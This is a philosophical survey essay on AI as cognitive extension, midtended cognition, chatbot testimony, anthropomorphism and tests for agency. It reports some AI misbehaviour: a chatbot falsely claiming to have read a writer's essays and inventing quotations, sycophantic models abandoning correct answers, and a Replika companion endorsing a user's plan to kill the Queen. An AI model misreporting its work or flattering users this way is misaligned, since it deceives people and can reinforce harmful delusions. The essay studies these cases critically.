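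"AI Extenders", a 2019 paper by José Hernández-Orallo and Karina Vold, defines a cognitive extender as an external element, physical or virtual, that is "coupled to enable, aid, enhance, or improve cognition", and whose benefit disappears when the element is removed. The person may then be worse off than before she used it, if she has lost a skill in the meantime. Drugs don't count because they act inside the head, and learning a rule doesn't count because the learner can then do without the teacher. An AI extender is an AI tool that meets this definition, is coupled so closely to a person that it works as part of her thinking, and isn't autonomous itself.

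Hernández-Orallo and Vold's main example is translation. Someone who gives a program a whole text and takes back the result has outsourced the job. If she studies the result and picks up elegant phrases, she has also internalized something. Extension begins when she works with the program interactively, handing it the easy passages, learning where it fails and correcting what makes no sense. If she knows a little of both languages, she and the program can produce a better translation than either could alone. Hernández-Orallo and Vold consider the program's lack of autonomy crucial, since otherwise this would be a collaboration.

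Removing a tool doesn't show whether it extended the agent (A[E]) or worked alongside it as a partner (A + E), because a pair also loses its joint abilities when one partner leaves. In Brey's example, a landlord can't work out how much rice to plant after his expert resigns. The distinction therefore has to rest on close coupling and the tool's lack of autonomy. Hernández-Orallo and Vold mainly use "lack of autonomy" to mean that the tool doesn't perform tasks on its own. A tool can lack autonomy in this sense and still affect what its user does. The smart racket can't play a point without a player, but it can turn her drop shot into a drive.

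The navigation app also meets these criteria, since it is closely coupled to the driver and can't drive, so she and the app are A[E]. But suppose the app learns her habits. At eight on Monday it suggests the office as her destination before she has typed anything, and she accepts with a tap. Usually this just saves time. But if she had half thought of visiting her sister first, she may accept the suggestion without asking herself where to go first. The app is as closely coupled to her as before and still does nothing alone, but there is less reason to call the journey hers, because that depended on her choosing where to go.

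A writing assistant can fall on either side of the line. It works like the interactive translator, only faster, when it completes a half-typed word, but it does a batch job when the writer asks for an entire email reply. So the notation describes ways of using a program more than kinds of program, and a writer may switch between these uses several times on one page.

Hernández-Orallo and Vold expect future extenders to learn from the people they extend. They imagine a system that discovers that someone often says a particular word just before making a compelling argument, and suggests the word to prompt more of them. But the person said the word because they already had an argument, so the system might teach them to say it without having one. Hernández-Orallo and Vold also warn that companies may have commercial reasons to let people's reliance grow faster than their abilities, until users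 lose control of the arrangement.

### Midtended cognition

Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo think neither extension nor partnership properly describes such cases. They start with a conversation at a conference, in which a speaker says that the philosopher Gilles Deleuze is inspiring but his writing is too… and can't find the word. A colleague offers "abstruse". The speaker accepts the word, and it expresses an opinion she really holds.

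If software had offered the word, it would have done more than Otto's notebook, which only returns what he put in. But Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo deny that it would be a colleague, because they think generative systems have no purposes of their own. They call the output "purpose-structured". It has the form of purposeful work because human purposes shaped the training data and people's feedback keeps the output within bounds they accept. They compare it to a layout of road signs that an AI system generates from traffic data. Every sign has a function, although neither the signs nor the system intends drivers to slow down.

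They call the middle case "midtended cognition", between intended and extended. The definition involves a cognitive agent X (in the example, the speaker), a generative system Y (the software) and a cognitive product Z (her sentence about Deleuze). Midtention takes place when Y's interventions become constitutive of X's intentional generation of Z, and X keeps some sense of agency or authorship over Z.

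Two loops produce the sentence. In one, the writer reads what is on the page, forms an idea of what should follow, types and reads again. In the other, the system adds to the text one fragment at a time. Both can run at once without midtention, as when a writer ignores every suggestion on her screen. Midtention requires the system's loop to become nested in the writer's. For example, she types "his writing is too", the system proposes "abstruse", and she adopts it as what she meant. Her next thought and the system's next suggestion then both start from a sentence that contains the word.

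Much of this argument depends on the word "constitutive", which a defender of embedded cognition could dispute. On that view, the suggestion caused the writer to think of "abstruse", but she alone formed the intention. For Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo, the system's contribution becomes part of her creative process because she adopts the word, but people also adopt advice. Their account is more useful for its two scales, which describe how finely a person's contributions and a machine's can be mixed.

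| Level | Depth: the unit at which person and system interact | Width: what the system draws on |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A finished work | The last word typed |
| 1 | A sentence or paragraph | The previous sentence |
| 2 | A word | The whole text being written |
| 3 | A letter, or a movement the writer is barely aware of | Material beyond the text, such as selected sources and notes |
| 4 | The body's sense of its own position | Everything the writer has written and read |
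| 5 | Activity in the brain | (no such level) |

Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo classify exchanges at depths 0 and 1 as conversation, even when one party is a machine. Midtention is in the middle of the scale, at the level of words and movements. They call integration at the deepest level "introtension" and consider it not yet available to the public, though experimental speech prostheses that use language models already work at that level.

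Depth measures how small a piece the writer and the system pass between them, and width measures how much material the system uses to produce its piece. Someone applying for a job might ask an assistant with access to everything she has ever written and read to compose the whole letter. The depth is 0 because the piece is a finished work, and the width is 4 because the assistant can draw on all of that material. She might instead give an assistant the advertisement and two of her old letters and trade paragraphs with it, rewriting each one before asking for the next. The depth is then 1 because the piece is a paragraph, and the width is 3 because the material goes beyond the letter itself. Or she might type the letter on her phone, whose keyboard suggests each next word from the sentence so far, which gives depth 2 and width 1.

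Only the phone keyboard can produce midtended cognition, and it has almost no information about the applicant. The assistant that could best imitate her counts as a conversation partner. Depth therefore doesn't measure how much of the letter the machine writes, since the keyboard might supply five words in a hundred while the assistant, at depth 0, supplies all of them. Width combines sensitivity to the present context with sensitivity to the person's history, and Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo suggest in a note that these could be separate scales. The difference matters for anticipation because a system can process a thousand pages of an employer's guidelines without gaining any information about the applicant.

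When they wrote the paper, Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo thought that errors were keeping midtention narrow, and that generative AI might be reaching a plateau. AI has kept improving since then, and by late 2026 agents often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. But an agent that works alone and returns with a finished product is operating at depth 0. More capable models make suggestions that are more worth adopting, but those suggestions aren't necessarily mixed more finely with what people write.

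### Is it enough to feel like the author?

The definition requires X to keep "some sense" of authorship. This usefully excludes an applicant who pastes in a paragraph and thinks of it as the machine's. But a sense of authorship doesn't reliably show who created something. A songwriter can sincerely believe she composed a tune she half remembers from elsewhere, and people rereading their school essays may find it hard to believe they wrote them.

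Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo argue from examples rather than experiments. The studies of autopilots and helpful cursors offer some indirect evidence that the sense of agency weakens when a machine does most of the work and may survive milder help, though the cursor study relied on intentional binding, a disputed measure. If the same pattern held for writing, people would tend to disown a letter that a machine wrote in full and to claim one they wrote with its word-by-word suggestions. It might not hold, because writers can read a suggested word and delete it, while people moving a pointer don't check every small part of its path.

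Experiments on writing also need to separate feeling like the author from claiming to be the author. A minister who delivers a speech written by a civil servant claims it in public but may not feel like its author at all. Researchers who only asked people whose name should appear on an AI-assisted text would learn about conventions of credit but very little about midtention.

A sincere feeling of authorship can have better or worse grounds. Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo list several reasons why someone might adopt a suggested word. It may be the word she was about to use, one she would have used with a clearer mind, or one she would have found by doing some research. Or she may accept it out of trust, laziness or fear that her own standards are lower than the machine's. The speaker at the conference had an opinion of Deleuze before she heard "abstruse", and would have turned down "dull".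 A tired writer may have had no opinion until the suggestion supplied one, and an assistant might shift its users' views in the same way.

One could test whether a suggestion shapes what writers believe they meant by giving different writers different completions of the same unfinished sentence. If those who received "abstruse", "dense" and "pompous" were all equally sure that their word was what they had meant, their certainty would come from the suggestion.

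A system can also shape a text that contains none of the system's words. Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo mention the idea of writing against the machine, in which a writer uses its suggestions to find out what she doesn't want to say. She has good reason to feel like the author, although she might have written something quite different without the suggestions. The definition covers adopted contributions, so it has no obvious place for rejected ones that changed the result.

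In their most troubling example, a diner who has ordered fish on a hot day hesitates over a long wine list, and her AI glasses quietly recommend a white that suits the meal and her taste. It feels like the wine she wanted, and she might have picked it unaided. The same is true of two other wines on the list, but the glasses recommend this one because someone paid to promote it. Checking whether the glasses predicted her taste correctly wouldn't reveal the payment's influence, because any of the three wines would have passed.

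Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo accept that a sense of authorship doesn't guarantee an authentic result, and add that close personal tuning can mislead. Heersmink counted tailoring as a sign of integration, but Otto tailored his notebook himself. The company that tunes a language model may do so for its own benefit as well as the user's, without her being able to tell. A stricter condition than theirs would require both that she would have refused a suggestion that didn't fit what she had in mind and that no one else had a stake in which fitting suggestion she was offered. The speaker with the helpful colleague meets both requirements. The diner meets only the first, and she can't find out about the second by examining how the choice felt.

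## What changes when a tool uses language?

The diner's glasses could recommend a wine by lighting up a line on the menu, or a voice in her ear could tell her that the white goes well with fish. Money would influence both recommendations equally, but she could answer the voice because, unlike a cane, it gives her something to agree or disagree with. If she said she finds that grape too sweet, its next sentence would take her objection into account.

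Don Ihde described four relations people can have with a technology, including "embodiment", in which he placed both the cane and the hammer. *Machine Learning Uncertainty as a Design Material* (2021) lists the four in a notation where brackets join things the person experiences together and an arrow points to what she attends to.

| Relation | Schema | Examples | What the person attends to |
|---|---|---|---|
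| Embodiment | (I–technology) → world | Glasses, a cane | The world, through the tool |
| Hermeneutic | I → (technology–world) | Thermometers, maps | A display that she reads to learn about the world |
| Alterity | I → technology (–world) | Cash machines, robots | The technology itself, as a quasi-other |
| Background | I (–technology/world) | Heating, a thermostat | Something else, while the technology affects her surroundings |

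A quasi-other is a technology that people deal with as if it were another being. The term applies even to cash machines. Customers answer the machine's prompts and wait for its response without supposing that it has a mind.

A conversational system can move through all four relations in a couple of minutes. Suppose a gardener asks her phone why her tomato leaves are turning yellow. While she dictates, she thinks about the plant and not the microphone, so this is an embodiment relation. The reply lists the signs of a nitrogen shortage, and she compares them with the leaves as she might use a chart, which is a hermeneutic relation. When she objects that she fed the plant last week, the next reply contains an apology and a new diagnosis of overwatering. She is annoyed with the system for giving in so quickly, so she is now in an alterity relation with it. Throughout, stored notes from her earlier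 conversations shape every reply without her thinking about them, which is a background relation.

*The Instrumental Dissolution of Typing* (2026) presents these relations as a historical progression, from the keyboard as an extension of the body to voice systems that people talk to, and then to AI that works unnoticed. The gardener's case suggests that people also move back and forth between these relations in ordinary use. Mykhailov (2025) asks whether AI systems might be quasi-others in a more radical sense than earlier machines. One reason to think so is that a cash machine shows every customer the same questions, whereas the second reply the gardener received depended on her objection to the first.

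### When the notebook answers

Otto treats his notebook as his own memory. In *Hallucinating with AI* (2025), the philosopher Lucy Osler imagines an "LLM-Otto" who relies on a chatbot instead. It stores their past conversations and reminds him of his favourite places in New York when he asks. He can reach it easily, trusts it and uses it without thinking, and its answers are tailored to him. By the usual criteria, the chatbot is about as well integrated into his remembering as the notebook is into Otto's.

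The chatbot lists the nonexistent Yankee Museum for Contemporary Art among Otto's favourites, and he searches Manhattan for a place he "remembers". If the chatbot also generated a photograph of him standing inside, he might come to remember a visit that never happened. Osler argues that because the chatbot is part of how Otto remembers, his remembering itself has gone wrong, and he has not merely accepted a false statement.

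Epistemologists usually distinguish memory, which preserves a belief someone already had, from testimony, which gives them a belief on another person's word. When Otto reads "53rd Street" in his own handwriting, he relies on a judgement he once made. A chatbot's reply may combine memory and testimony. If it lists Otto's favourites, one might come from something he typed last month and the next might have no basis in his life, but both appear in the same list and style. In the paper notebook, someone forging an entry would have to imitate his handwriting.

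Otto could protect himself by opening the old conversation and checking what he had typed. The saved transcript would then serve as his notebook, and the chatbot would be more like a secretary who summarizes it. Clark and Chalmers were unsure whether belief requires past endorsement, but here that condition separates the favourites Otto chose from the one the model made up. Without it, Otto would count as having believed in the Yankee Museum all along, provided the chatbot would reliably have listed it.

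Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo say that working with generative AI is closer to social cognition, in which people think together, than to the classic cases of extended mind, though not equivalent to it. Otto can ask a chatbot to explain what it wrote, which he can't do with his notebook, but the explanation may also be made up.

### Signs that nobody wrote

One can ask whether a chatbot's sentence means anything before asking whether to believe it. Philosophers call the property of being about something "intentionality". A road sign showing a leaping deer has only derived intentionality, because it is about deer only because road authorities and drivers use it that way. John Searle made the general point in 1980 when he wrote that "our tools are extensions of our purposes".

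*Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (Stone and Stojnić 2026) uses the example of an electronic sign at a rail station. Nobody types the announcement that a particular train is nine minutes late, but engineers decided which data the sign would report and in what words. Its new messages therefore mean something for the same reason that the painted deer does.

A chatbot's engineers don't decide what it will output in this way, and no rule links each sentence to a fact it is supposed to report. Stone and Stojnić conclude that the output's meaning can't come straightforwardly from the designers' intentions.

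Anandi Hattiangadi and Anders Schoubye draw a more drastic conclusion in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025), although they allow that people can gain knowledge from these outputs. They think that what words mean often depends on the speaker's intentions. Stone and Stojnić illustrate this traditional view with the sentence "He noticed a weird racket in the closet", which could be about sports equipment or a noise. On this view, the speaker's intention decides which, and a language model seems to have no such intention.

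Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, defend a middle position. They compare language models to printing presses and photocopiers, and argue that even entirely new text may have derivative meaning. If so, a chatbot's sentences would owe their meaning to the people whose writing the model learned from, rather than to its engineers.

Stone and Stojnić think less is needed for meaning, because even human sentences can mean things that nobody intended. In one of their examples, a doctor writes a message to remind his child about a school test at four o'clock but sends it to a nurse, who tests a patient at that time. If he complains, she can fairly say that she followed his instructions, because the words had a public meaning that didn't depend on what he intended.

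Stone and Stojnić also argue that critics of chatbots need this public meaning. In 2025 the writer Amanda Guinzburg asked ChatGPT to help her choose essays to send to a literary agent. It replied that it was reading "every word" and quoted lines she had never written, although it had not retrieved the essays. To call those replies false, we have to accept that they meant something. A sceptic could say instead that the replies only led Guinzburg to false conclusions. Stone and Stojnić find such rewording cumbersome, which is a fair complaint but doesn't show that the sceptic is wrong.

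The doctor's message is better evidence, but unlike a chatbot's reply, it has a sender who can apologize for it and whom the hospital can hold responsible. Haraway called writing the technology of cyborgs, but the writers she admired chose their words and had something at stake in them. A chatbot can produce a clear English sentence that neither its user nor its designers meant, so Searle's remark about tools and purposes applies less well to a chatbot than to the station sign.

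### Testimony or a reading?

Suppose a pharmacy's chatbot generates the answer that two medicines are safe to take together. If this is testimony, the customer should trust it as she would trust a pharmacist, who knows the subject and can be held to account for a mistake. Sparrow et al. (2025), in *The Testimony Gap*, argue that nobody can hold a machine to account, so its "assertions" can justify a belief only where someone accepts responsibility for them. On this view, the customer has good grounds to believe the answer if the pharmacy accepts responsibility for it, as it does for its printed leaflets, but not if the pharmacy disclaims everything the chatbot generates.

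*How is "AI testimony" possible?* defends a "technological testimony" that isn't modelled on human speakers. But calling a tool's output "testimony" doesn't by itself give the customer anyone to complain to, so a defender of this view would have to explain what replaces the pharmacist's accountability.

If the answer is more like an instrument reading, she should instead ask how accurate the system has been. Someone who finds an unlabelled thermometer on a beach can test it in melting ice and boiling water, and then has good reason to trust its readings even though nobody has vouched for it. Responsibility is therefore not the only basis for trust. Researchers could likewise test the pharmacy's chatbot on thousands of pairs of medicines whose interactions are known.

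A language model is harder to test than a thermometer for two reasons. A thermometer measures one quantity, but a language model answers questions about almost anything, and getting capital cities right is little evidence that it will be right about medicines. Its answers can also depend on what the questioner hopes to hear. Stone and Stojnić cite research by Sharma and colleagues, who found that many chatbots gave warmer feedback on work the user cared about and often retreated from correct answers when challenged. A test with neutrally worded questions could miss how a model responds when a worried customer pushes for the answer she wants.

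Neither account has to fit every case. In an abstract published by UC Irvine (2026), a philosopher proposes four models of how people get knowledge from generative AI, which treat it as an external instrument, an artificial agent, part of an extended agent or part of a group agent, and suggests that different models may suit different technologies. *Fictionalism about Chatbots* (Mallory, 2023) treats people's interactions with chatbots as a kind of make-believe and connects them with the way scientists learn from instruments. People could then talk to a chatbot as if it were a speaker while basing their trust in it on its test results.

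*Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026) describes language models as increasingly functioning as "epistemic agents", which pursue goals to do with knowledge and shape what whole societies know. The paper emphasizes reliability and calibration, meaning that confidence should match accuracy. These requirements are close to those for a good instrument, but the paper extends them from individual users to society. An individual user might be satisfied with a system that is right 99 times in 100, while a health service would also have to worry about millions of people receiving the same wrong answer.

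### Who is on the other side?

In the 1960s Joseph Weizenbaum built ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist by using simple rules to turn people's statements into questions. He reported that users felt as if they were talking to a sympathetic listener. The tendency to overestimate what such programs can do became known as the ELIZA effect. It is the classic example of misplaced anthropomorphism, which means attributing human qualities to things that lack them.

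Modern systems do far more than ELIZA, but some writers still think it is a mistake to call them partners. Microsoft's *Extending Human Intelligence Through AI* argues that language models extend patterns of human understanding already present in language, and warns that people who mistake them for autonomous minds may trust them too much. But people also rely too much on things they consider mindless, such as navigation apps, so they could still trust language models too much without mistaking them for minds.

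Luciano Floridi, a philosopher of information, describes AI as "agency without intelligence", which makes it neither a partner nor an inert tool. He argues that engineers have separated the ability to complete a task from the need to be intelligent while doing it. A program can win at chess, for example, without knowing what a game is. This explains how a chatbot can give a useful reply without understanding the question. But "agency" in Floridi's sense does not require acting for reasons, so his account leaves open whether language models are agents in any stronger sense.

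A conversation may not require two minds. *Conversing with a Conversational Agent* (2026) argues that a machine's lack of an inner life isn't enough to show that the exchange is only a simulated conversation. People develop hypotheses and revise arguments through these exchanges whether or not the machine has an inner life, just as a chess player who practises against a computer is still playing chess.

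*The Epistemic Politics of AI Anthropomorphism* (Bye and Kuhlmann, 2026) criticizes how companies and regulators treat users who have long or personal conversations with AI. Bye and Kuhlmann accept that some systems exploit people's attachment and that vulnerable users need protection, but they object to presuming that anyone who values a relationship with an AI is confused. They say that many neurodivergent users know perfectly well what they are talking to. When OpenAI retired its GPT-4o model in 2026, affecting an estimated 800,000 users, commentators took many of their complaints as further evidence of unhealthy dependence.

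This is a good argument against diagnosing people from the way they talk to a machine. But Bye and Kuhlmann deliberately leave open whether users' interpretations are correct, and a user who is right about what a conversation meant to her can still be wrong about what the system did. Guinzburg, for example, could have known she was talking to a program and still believed it had read her essays.

In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, David Chalmers, who invented the Otto thought experiment with Clark, tries to identify what users are talking to. His abstract describes "quasi-agents" with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. Roughly, a system has a quasi-belief if its behaviour can be interpreted as that of something with the belief. This definition leaves open whether the system has a mind.

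*Where is the Mind?* (2026) explains how Chalmers decides what to identify as the quasi-agent. He rejects the model because it is an abstract object that doesn't change as a conversation develops. He rejects the hardware because successive replies may come from computers in New York, Texas and California. A "virtual instance", a running copy of the model in software, can also change midway through a conversation if the service switches to a different model. Chalmers therefore identifies the quasi-agent with the thread, a sequence of virtual instances in which each takes over the conversation from the last. *Where is the Mind?*, however, prefers the virtual instance, even when the model changes.

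Others dispute whether there is anything to identify. The philosopher Jonathan Birch regards the characters people meet in chatbots as illusory. Geoff Keeling and Winnie Street answer in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (2026) that the characters are real and that we can make sense of them as having minds. They take no position on whether the characters are conscious.

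These distinctions affect how much a user's past experience should guide her trust. On Chalmers's view, the gardener who returns to the same conversation all summer has been talking to one quasi-agent that has a record of her plants. But how often its advice is wrong depends largely on the model, which the company can replace overnight. If it does, her good experience in June is weaker evidence about the advice she gets in August, even though she still seems to be talking to the same partner.

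### Extension without a boundary

In *4E cognition and the coevolution of human–AI interaction*, the philosopher Jörg Noller (2025) treats language models as part of extended human action, and thinks it is a mistake to choose between seeing them as partners and as mere instruments. ("4E" refers to theories that cognition is embodied, embedded, enactive and extended.) To Ihde's four relations he adds "extension relations", in which an AI system becomes part of how a person thinks and acts, and changes which purposes she considers and which actions seem possible to her. Noller says this doesn't make the machine autonomous. Unlike a notebook, a language model takes part by responding in language, but the intentions remain human.

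Someone planning a career change might start by asking a chatbot which course to take and, after a long exchange, begin to wonder whether she wants to leave her job at all. The exchange has led her to question her goal, whereas a ladder would only help her reach it. Noller's account fits this case better than one that assumes people settle their goals before they use a tool.

Noller's account works less well when the system serves someone else. He cites Haraldsen's term "economic agency" for the company interests that digital tools bring into people's thinking, and Aagaard's complaint that theorists too readily assume harmony between people and their tools. If a chatbot steers the career changer towards courses whose providers pay for the referral, it still shapes her purposes and her sense of what is possible. It would therefore still count as an extension of her under Noller's definition,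 which is too broad in the same way as Brey's.

### A delusion with two participants

On Christmas Day 2021, Jaswant Singh Chail entered the grounds of Windsor Castle with a loaded crossbow and told a police officer that he had come to kill the Queen. In the weeks before, he had discussed the plan with Sarai, his companion on the chatbot app Replika. He believed he was a Sith assassin from *Star Wars*. Sarai replied that his plan was "very wise" and that he was well trained. When he asked whether Sarai still loved him knowing that he was an assassin, it replied, "Absolutely I do". Clinicians later judged that he had been suffering from psychosis.

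Osler uses the case to argue that a chatbot can be both a tool for thinking and a quasi-other. Sarai helped Chail store and develop his plans, as a journal might have, and it also seemed to accept him and agree with him. Osler calls the result a distributed delusion, one that a person and an AI system sustain through their interaction. She doesn't claim that the chatbot believed anything, or that Chail took it for a human being.

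Osler's explanation starts from how people ordinarily check what is real. If she hears a ringing noise, she asks her partner whether he hears it too, in case it is her tinnitus. A chatbot can seem to provide the same kind of confirmation, but it usually builds on whatever its user has said. Osler gives the example of asking Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, how to recover an inheritance that her mother is hiding in a Swiss vault. The reply accepts that the vault exists and suggests talking to her mother or hiring a lawyer.

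A tool that both stores its user's thoughts and responds to them as another person would is dangerous because those two jobs conflict. A notebook is useful because it keeps what its owner put there, whereas another person's agreement is evidence because she might have disagreed. Chail's chatbot told him that it loved him and gave him back his own story in a form that felt like someone else's judgement. Wittgenstein described a man who buys several copies of the morning paper to make sure that what it says is true. The chatbot's agreement was no better as evidence than those extra copies.

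One criminal case can't show how often this happens, or whether Chail would have gone to Windsor without Sarai. Osler notes that people with delusions often don't act on them. She suggests, as speculation, that Sarai's replies helped turn Chail's delusion into action. A defender of embedded cognition could also say that the delusion was Chail's alone and that the chatbot fed it. Osler accepts that her practical warnings would still apply under that description.

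She doubts that better design will remove the problem, because chatbots can't independently check most of what users tell them about their lives, and companies benefit from intimate conversations. The first reason is weaker, because a friend who has never met Osler's mother can't check the story either, but can still ask how Osler knows about the vault.

### Opinions by autocomplete

Experiments with writing assistants provide more systematic evidence that language from a machine can change what people think. *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch et al., 2023) reports an experiment in which people wrote a short post about whether social media is good for society. Some wrote without help, while others received suggestions from a language model that the researchers had set up to favour one side.

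People whose assistant favoured social media were 2.04 times as likely as the control group to argue that it is good (95 per cent confidence interval 1.83 to 2.30). Those whose assistant was critical of it were 2.0 times as likely to argue that it is bad (1.79 to 2.24). Some participants may have accepted sentences they didn't believe, perhaps because they were tired, but a survey afterwards found that their stated opinions had moved too. According to AIhub's *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (2023), most participants didn't notice the bias, and the team got a similar result with a second topic. Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, said that co-writing "doesn't really feel like I'm being persuaded".

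Sterling Williams-Ceci, Naaman, Jakesch and others published a larger follow-up in March 2026, *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*. In two preregistered experiments with 2,582 people in total, participants wrote about subjects such as the death penalty, standardized testing and voting by felons while an assistant offered biased completions. In a survey afterwards, their attitudes had moved towards the assistant's position. Particle.news' *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds* puts the shift at about 0.5 points on a scale from 1 to 5. That is a modest change for one person, but it could matter in a close vote if millions of people used the same assistant.

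The researchers biased the assistants on purpose, so the experiments don't show how biased ordinary products are. A survey taken straight after writing also doesn't show how long the change lasts. But the follow-up makes it less likely that participants were simply learning from good arguments. Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes* reports that the suggestions had a stronger effect than giving people arguments written in advance. It attributes this to users effectively writing the biased views themselves, which psychologists have found can change a person's attitudes.

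That can't be the whole explanation, because Particle.news reports that attitudes also shifted when people didn't accept the suggested text. Perhaps a suggestion affects which considerations come to mind even when the writer rejects its wording. If so, deleting the machine's sentences wouldn't fully remove its influence, and counting those sentences would underestimate that influence.

The researchers also told some participants about the bias before they wrote and others afterwards. Neuroscience News' *AI Autocomplete Covertly Shifts Human Opinions* reports that neither approach reduced the shift, which surprised Williams-Ceci because such warnings had worked against misinformation in earlier research. Wheeler wanted smart devices to draw attention to themselves so that people could question them, but these participants' opinions shifted even though they were told about the bias. A warning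 doesn't show a writer what she would have thought without the assistant. If she wrote down her opinion before turning it on, she would at least have something to compare with the finished text.

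## How can an agent be told from a tool?

The writing assistants in these experiments moved people's opinions towards positions that researchers had chosen in advance. We can explain this without assuming that the assistants were trying to persuade anyone. But when a software agent compares flights to Lisbon, people naturally say that it is trying to find a cheap one, and this may be literally true. Philosophers and computer scientists have proposed several tests for agency, the capacity to act for goals or reasons. A cane fails all of these tests, but they give different results for the navigation app, the writing assistant and the software agent, mainly because they set different conditions for having a goal.

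### Three ways to predict a machine

The American philosopher Daniel Dennett thought we should decide whether something is an agent by what kind of explanation best predicts its behaviour. From the physical stance, we predict its behaviour from its make-up and the laws of physics. From the design stance, we assume it will work as its designers intended, as when we expect an alarm clock to ring at seven. From the intentional stance, we treat it as a rational agent, attribute beliefs and desires to it, and work out what such an agent would do. Dennett thought a system is an agent if the intentional stance predicts its behaviour well where the other two are impractically laborious, and that no other sense of agency is worth having.

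*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) compares explaining a system by its goals with explaining it by its mechanism. Saying that a falling stone "wants" to reach the ground doesn't explain why it falls in a parabola, whereas Newton's laws do. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "if the room is too cold, start heating" and "keep the room near this temperature" are about equally simple. AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, contains a network that can choose a strong move without searching ahead. A mechanical description of the network would be an enormous list of numbers, whereas "it wants to win" is short and predicts a good deal.

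The cane and the notebook are like the stone, because assuming that a cane "wants" to find kerbs doesn't help anyone predict what it will do. The navigation app is more like AlphaGo. A driver who doesn't know how it searches a map can still predict that it will avoid a closed bridge by assuming it "wants" to get her there quickly. The writing assistant is harder to place, because assuming it "wants" to finish a sentence lets the user predict that a plausible phrase will appear, but not which one. The case for taking the intentional stance is strongest for the software agent. If one airline's site is down, the user expects the agent to try another, without needing to know which commands it will run.

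One drawback of this test is that its result depends partly on how much the observer knows. The engineer who wrote the route-finding program can predict the app from the design stance, so she has less need to attribute "desires" to it than the driver does. By this test, the same app would be less of an agent for her than for the driver, which would be odd.

### What the observer can see

In 2004, Luciano Floridi and Jeff Sanders defined an agent as a system that is interactive, autonomous and adaptable, as *Agentic AI, Medical Morality, and the Transformation of the Patient-Physician Relationship* (2026) recounts. A system is interactive if it and its surroundings act on each other. It is autonomous, in their narrow sense, if it can change its own state without an outside prompt. It is adaptable if its experience can change the rules by which it behaves. Whether a system meets these criteria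 depends on the level of abstraction, which is the set of features an observer has chosen to track. The table applies the criteria to the five tools at the level of what a user can see.

| Tool | Interactive | Autonomous | Adaptable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cane | Yes, through the hand | No | No |
| Notebook | Barely | No | No |
| Navigation app | Yes | Yes, when it changes the route although the driver has done nothing | Only if it learns her habits |
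| Writing assistant | Yes | No, it waits for the writer | Only if it learns the writer's habits |
| Software agent | Yes | Yes, it carries on after a single request | Yes, if it keeps track of what has failed |

An engineer who also tracks the traffic data reaching the app would not call it autonomous, because the new route is a direct response to that data. Floridi and Sanders would say that the driver and the engineer are both right, each at a stated level of abstraction. This is at least clearer than arguing about the app without stating a level.

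The criteria don't include goals, though, which makes them too broad, because a river can meet them. A river and its banks act on each other. To an observer who ignores the rainfall, the river rises without prompting, and the channel it cuts this year changes how it flows the next. The philosopher Leonard Dung avoids this problem by treating agency as a profile with several dimensions, one of which is goal-directedness. A river would score well on some dimensions but close to zero on goal-directedness.

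### Norms of its own

Xabier Barandiaran, Ezequiel Di Paolo and Marieke Rohde proposed a much more demanding test in 2009. They work in the enactive tradition, which explains minds by the way living things keep themselves going. Under their test, an agent must first be an individual, meaning that it produces or at least sustains itself and so marks itself off from its surroundings. Second, it must have its own norms, so that things can go well or badly for it according to what it needs to continue. Third, its interaction with its surroundings must be asymmetrical, meaning that the agent is the source of what happens and guides it by its own norms.

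*Transforming Agency* (Barandiaran and Almendros, 2024) illustrates agency with a bacterium swimming towards sugar. The bacterium's metabolism builds the membrane that separates it from the water. Sugar is therefore good for it and some other chemicals are bad for it, whatever anyone thinks, and it changes direction accordingly. Asymmetry matters too, because a hospital patient's needs can be met without the patient acting, as when a nurse does the work. People also have norms that go beyond survival. A woman who thinks of herself as a philosopher works hard to get a sentence right because her habits and projects have made her someone who cares about it.

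None of the five tools passes the test for agency. The navigation app has a standard of success, such as the shortest travel time, but its developers chose that standard, and nothing happens to the app if the driver is late. The software agent comes closest to meeting the asymmetry condition because it keeps working after one request. But the goal is still the traveller's, and the agent doesn't need the trip to continue existing.

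Barandiaran and Almendros apply the conditions to language models in more detail. On individuality, they find it hard to say what the system is. It might be the text passing through the model, the fixed operations that transform it, or the hardware, which works the same way whatever it computes. People build and maintain all of these. On norms, the model's training adjusts it to reduce an error that engineers defined. On asymmetry, the model does nothing until a prompt arrives, and then proceeds towards an output like a ball rolling downhill.

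Developers turn a language model into an AI agent by adding memory, planning, self-checking, outside tools and other models. Barandiaran and Almendros compare the result to the hero of the film *Memento*, who can't form new memories and relies on notes and photographs to pursue his plans. They accept that these additions can make a model partly more than reactive, because it changes the circumstances it reacts to. But they think the additions can't supply the other two conditions.

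This is why they conclude that language models are purpose-structured but not purposeful. The models' output takes its purposeful form from people, as Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo also say. But someone acting purposefully is concerned with the goal throughout the action. A person reaching for a bicycle is acting, but a person blown into it by the wind isn't, even if her hand ends up on the same handlebar.

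Barandiaran and Almendros wrote that a model never realizes it has made a mistake unless someone prompts it to look. That claim is now dated, because an AI agent can run the code it has written, receive an error message and try again without being asked. They could reply that the task and the training still determine what counts as an error. Their conclusion would then stand, but it would depend entirely on the requirement that an agent set its own norms.

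The demand that an agent have its own goals is reasonable for some purposes and too strict for others. A courier is plainly acting when she delivers parcels to addresses that other people choose. An enactivist would say that she took the job for reasons of her own, such as paying the rent. That explains well why the deliveries are part of her life. But something that pursued a borrowed goal just as persistently, and changed its methods when they failed, would still differ from a tool such as a cane in ways that matter to the people it affects. Barandiaran and Almendros write in a heading that language models "are not (autonomous) agents", and the brackets around "autonomous" allow for a weaker kind of agency.

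### Could a language model want anything?

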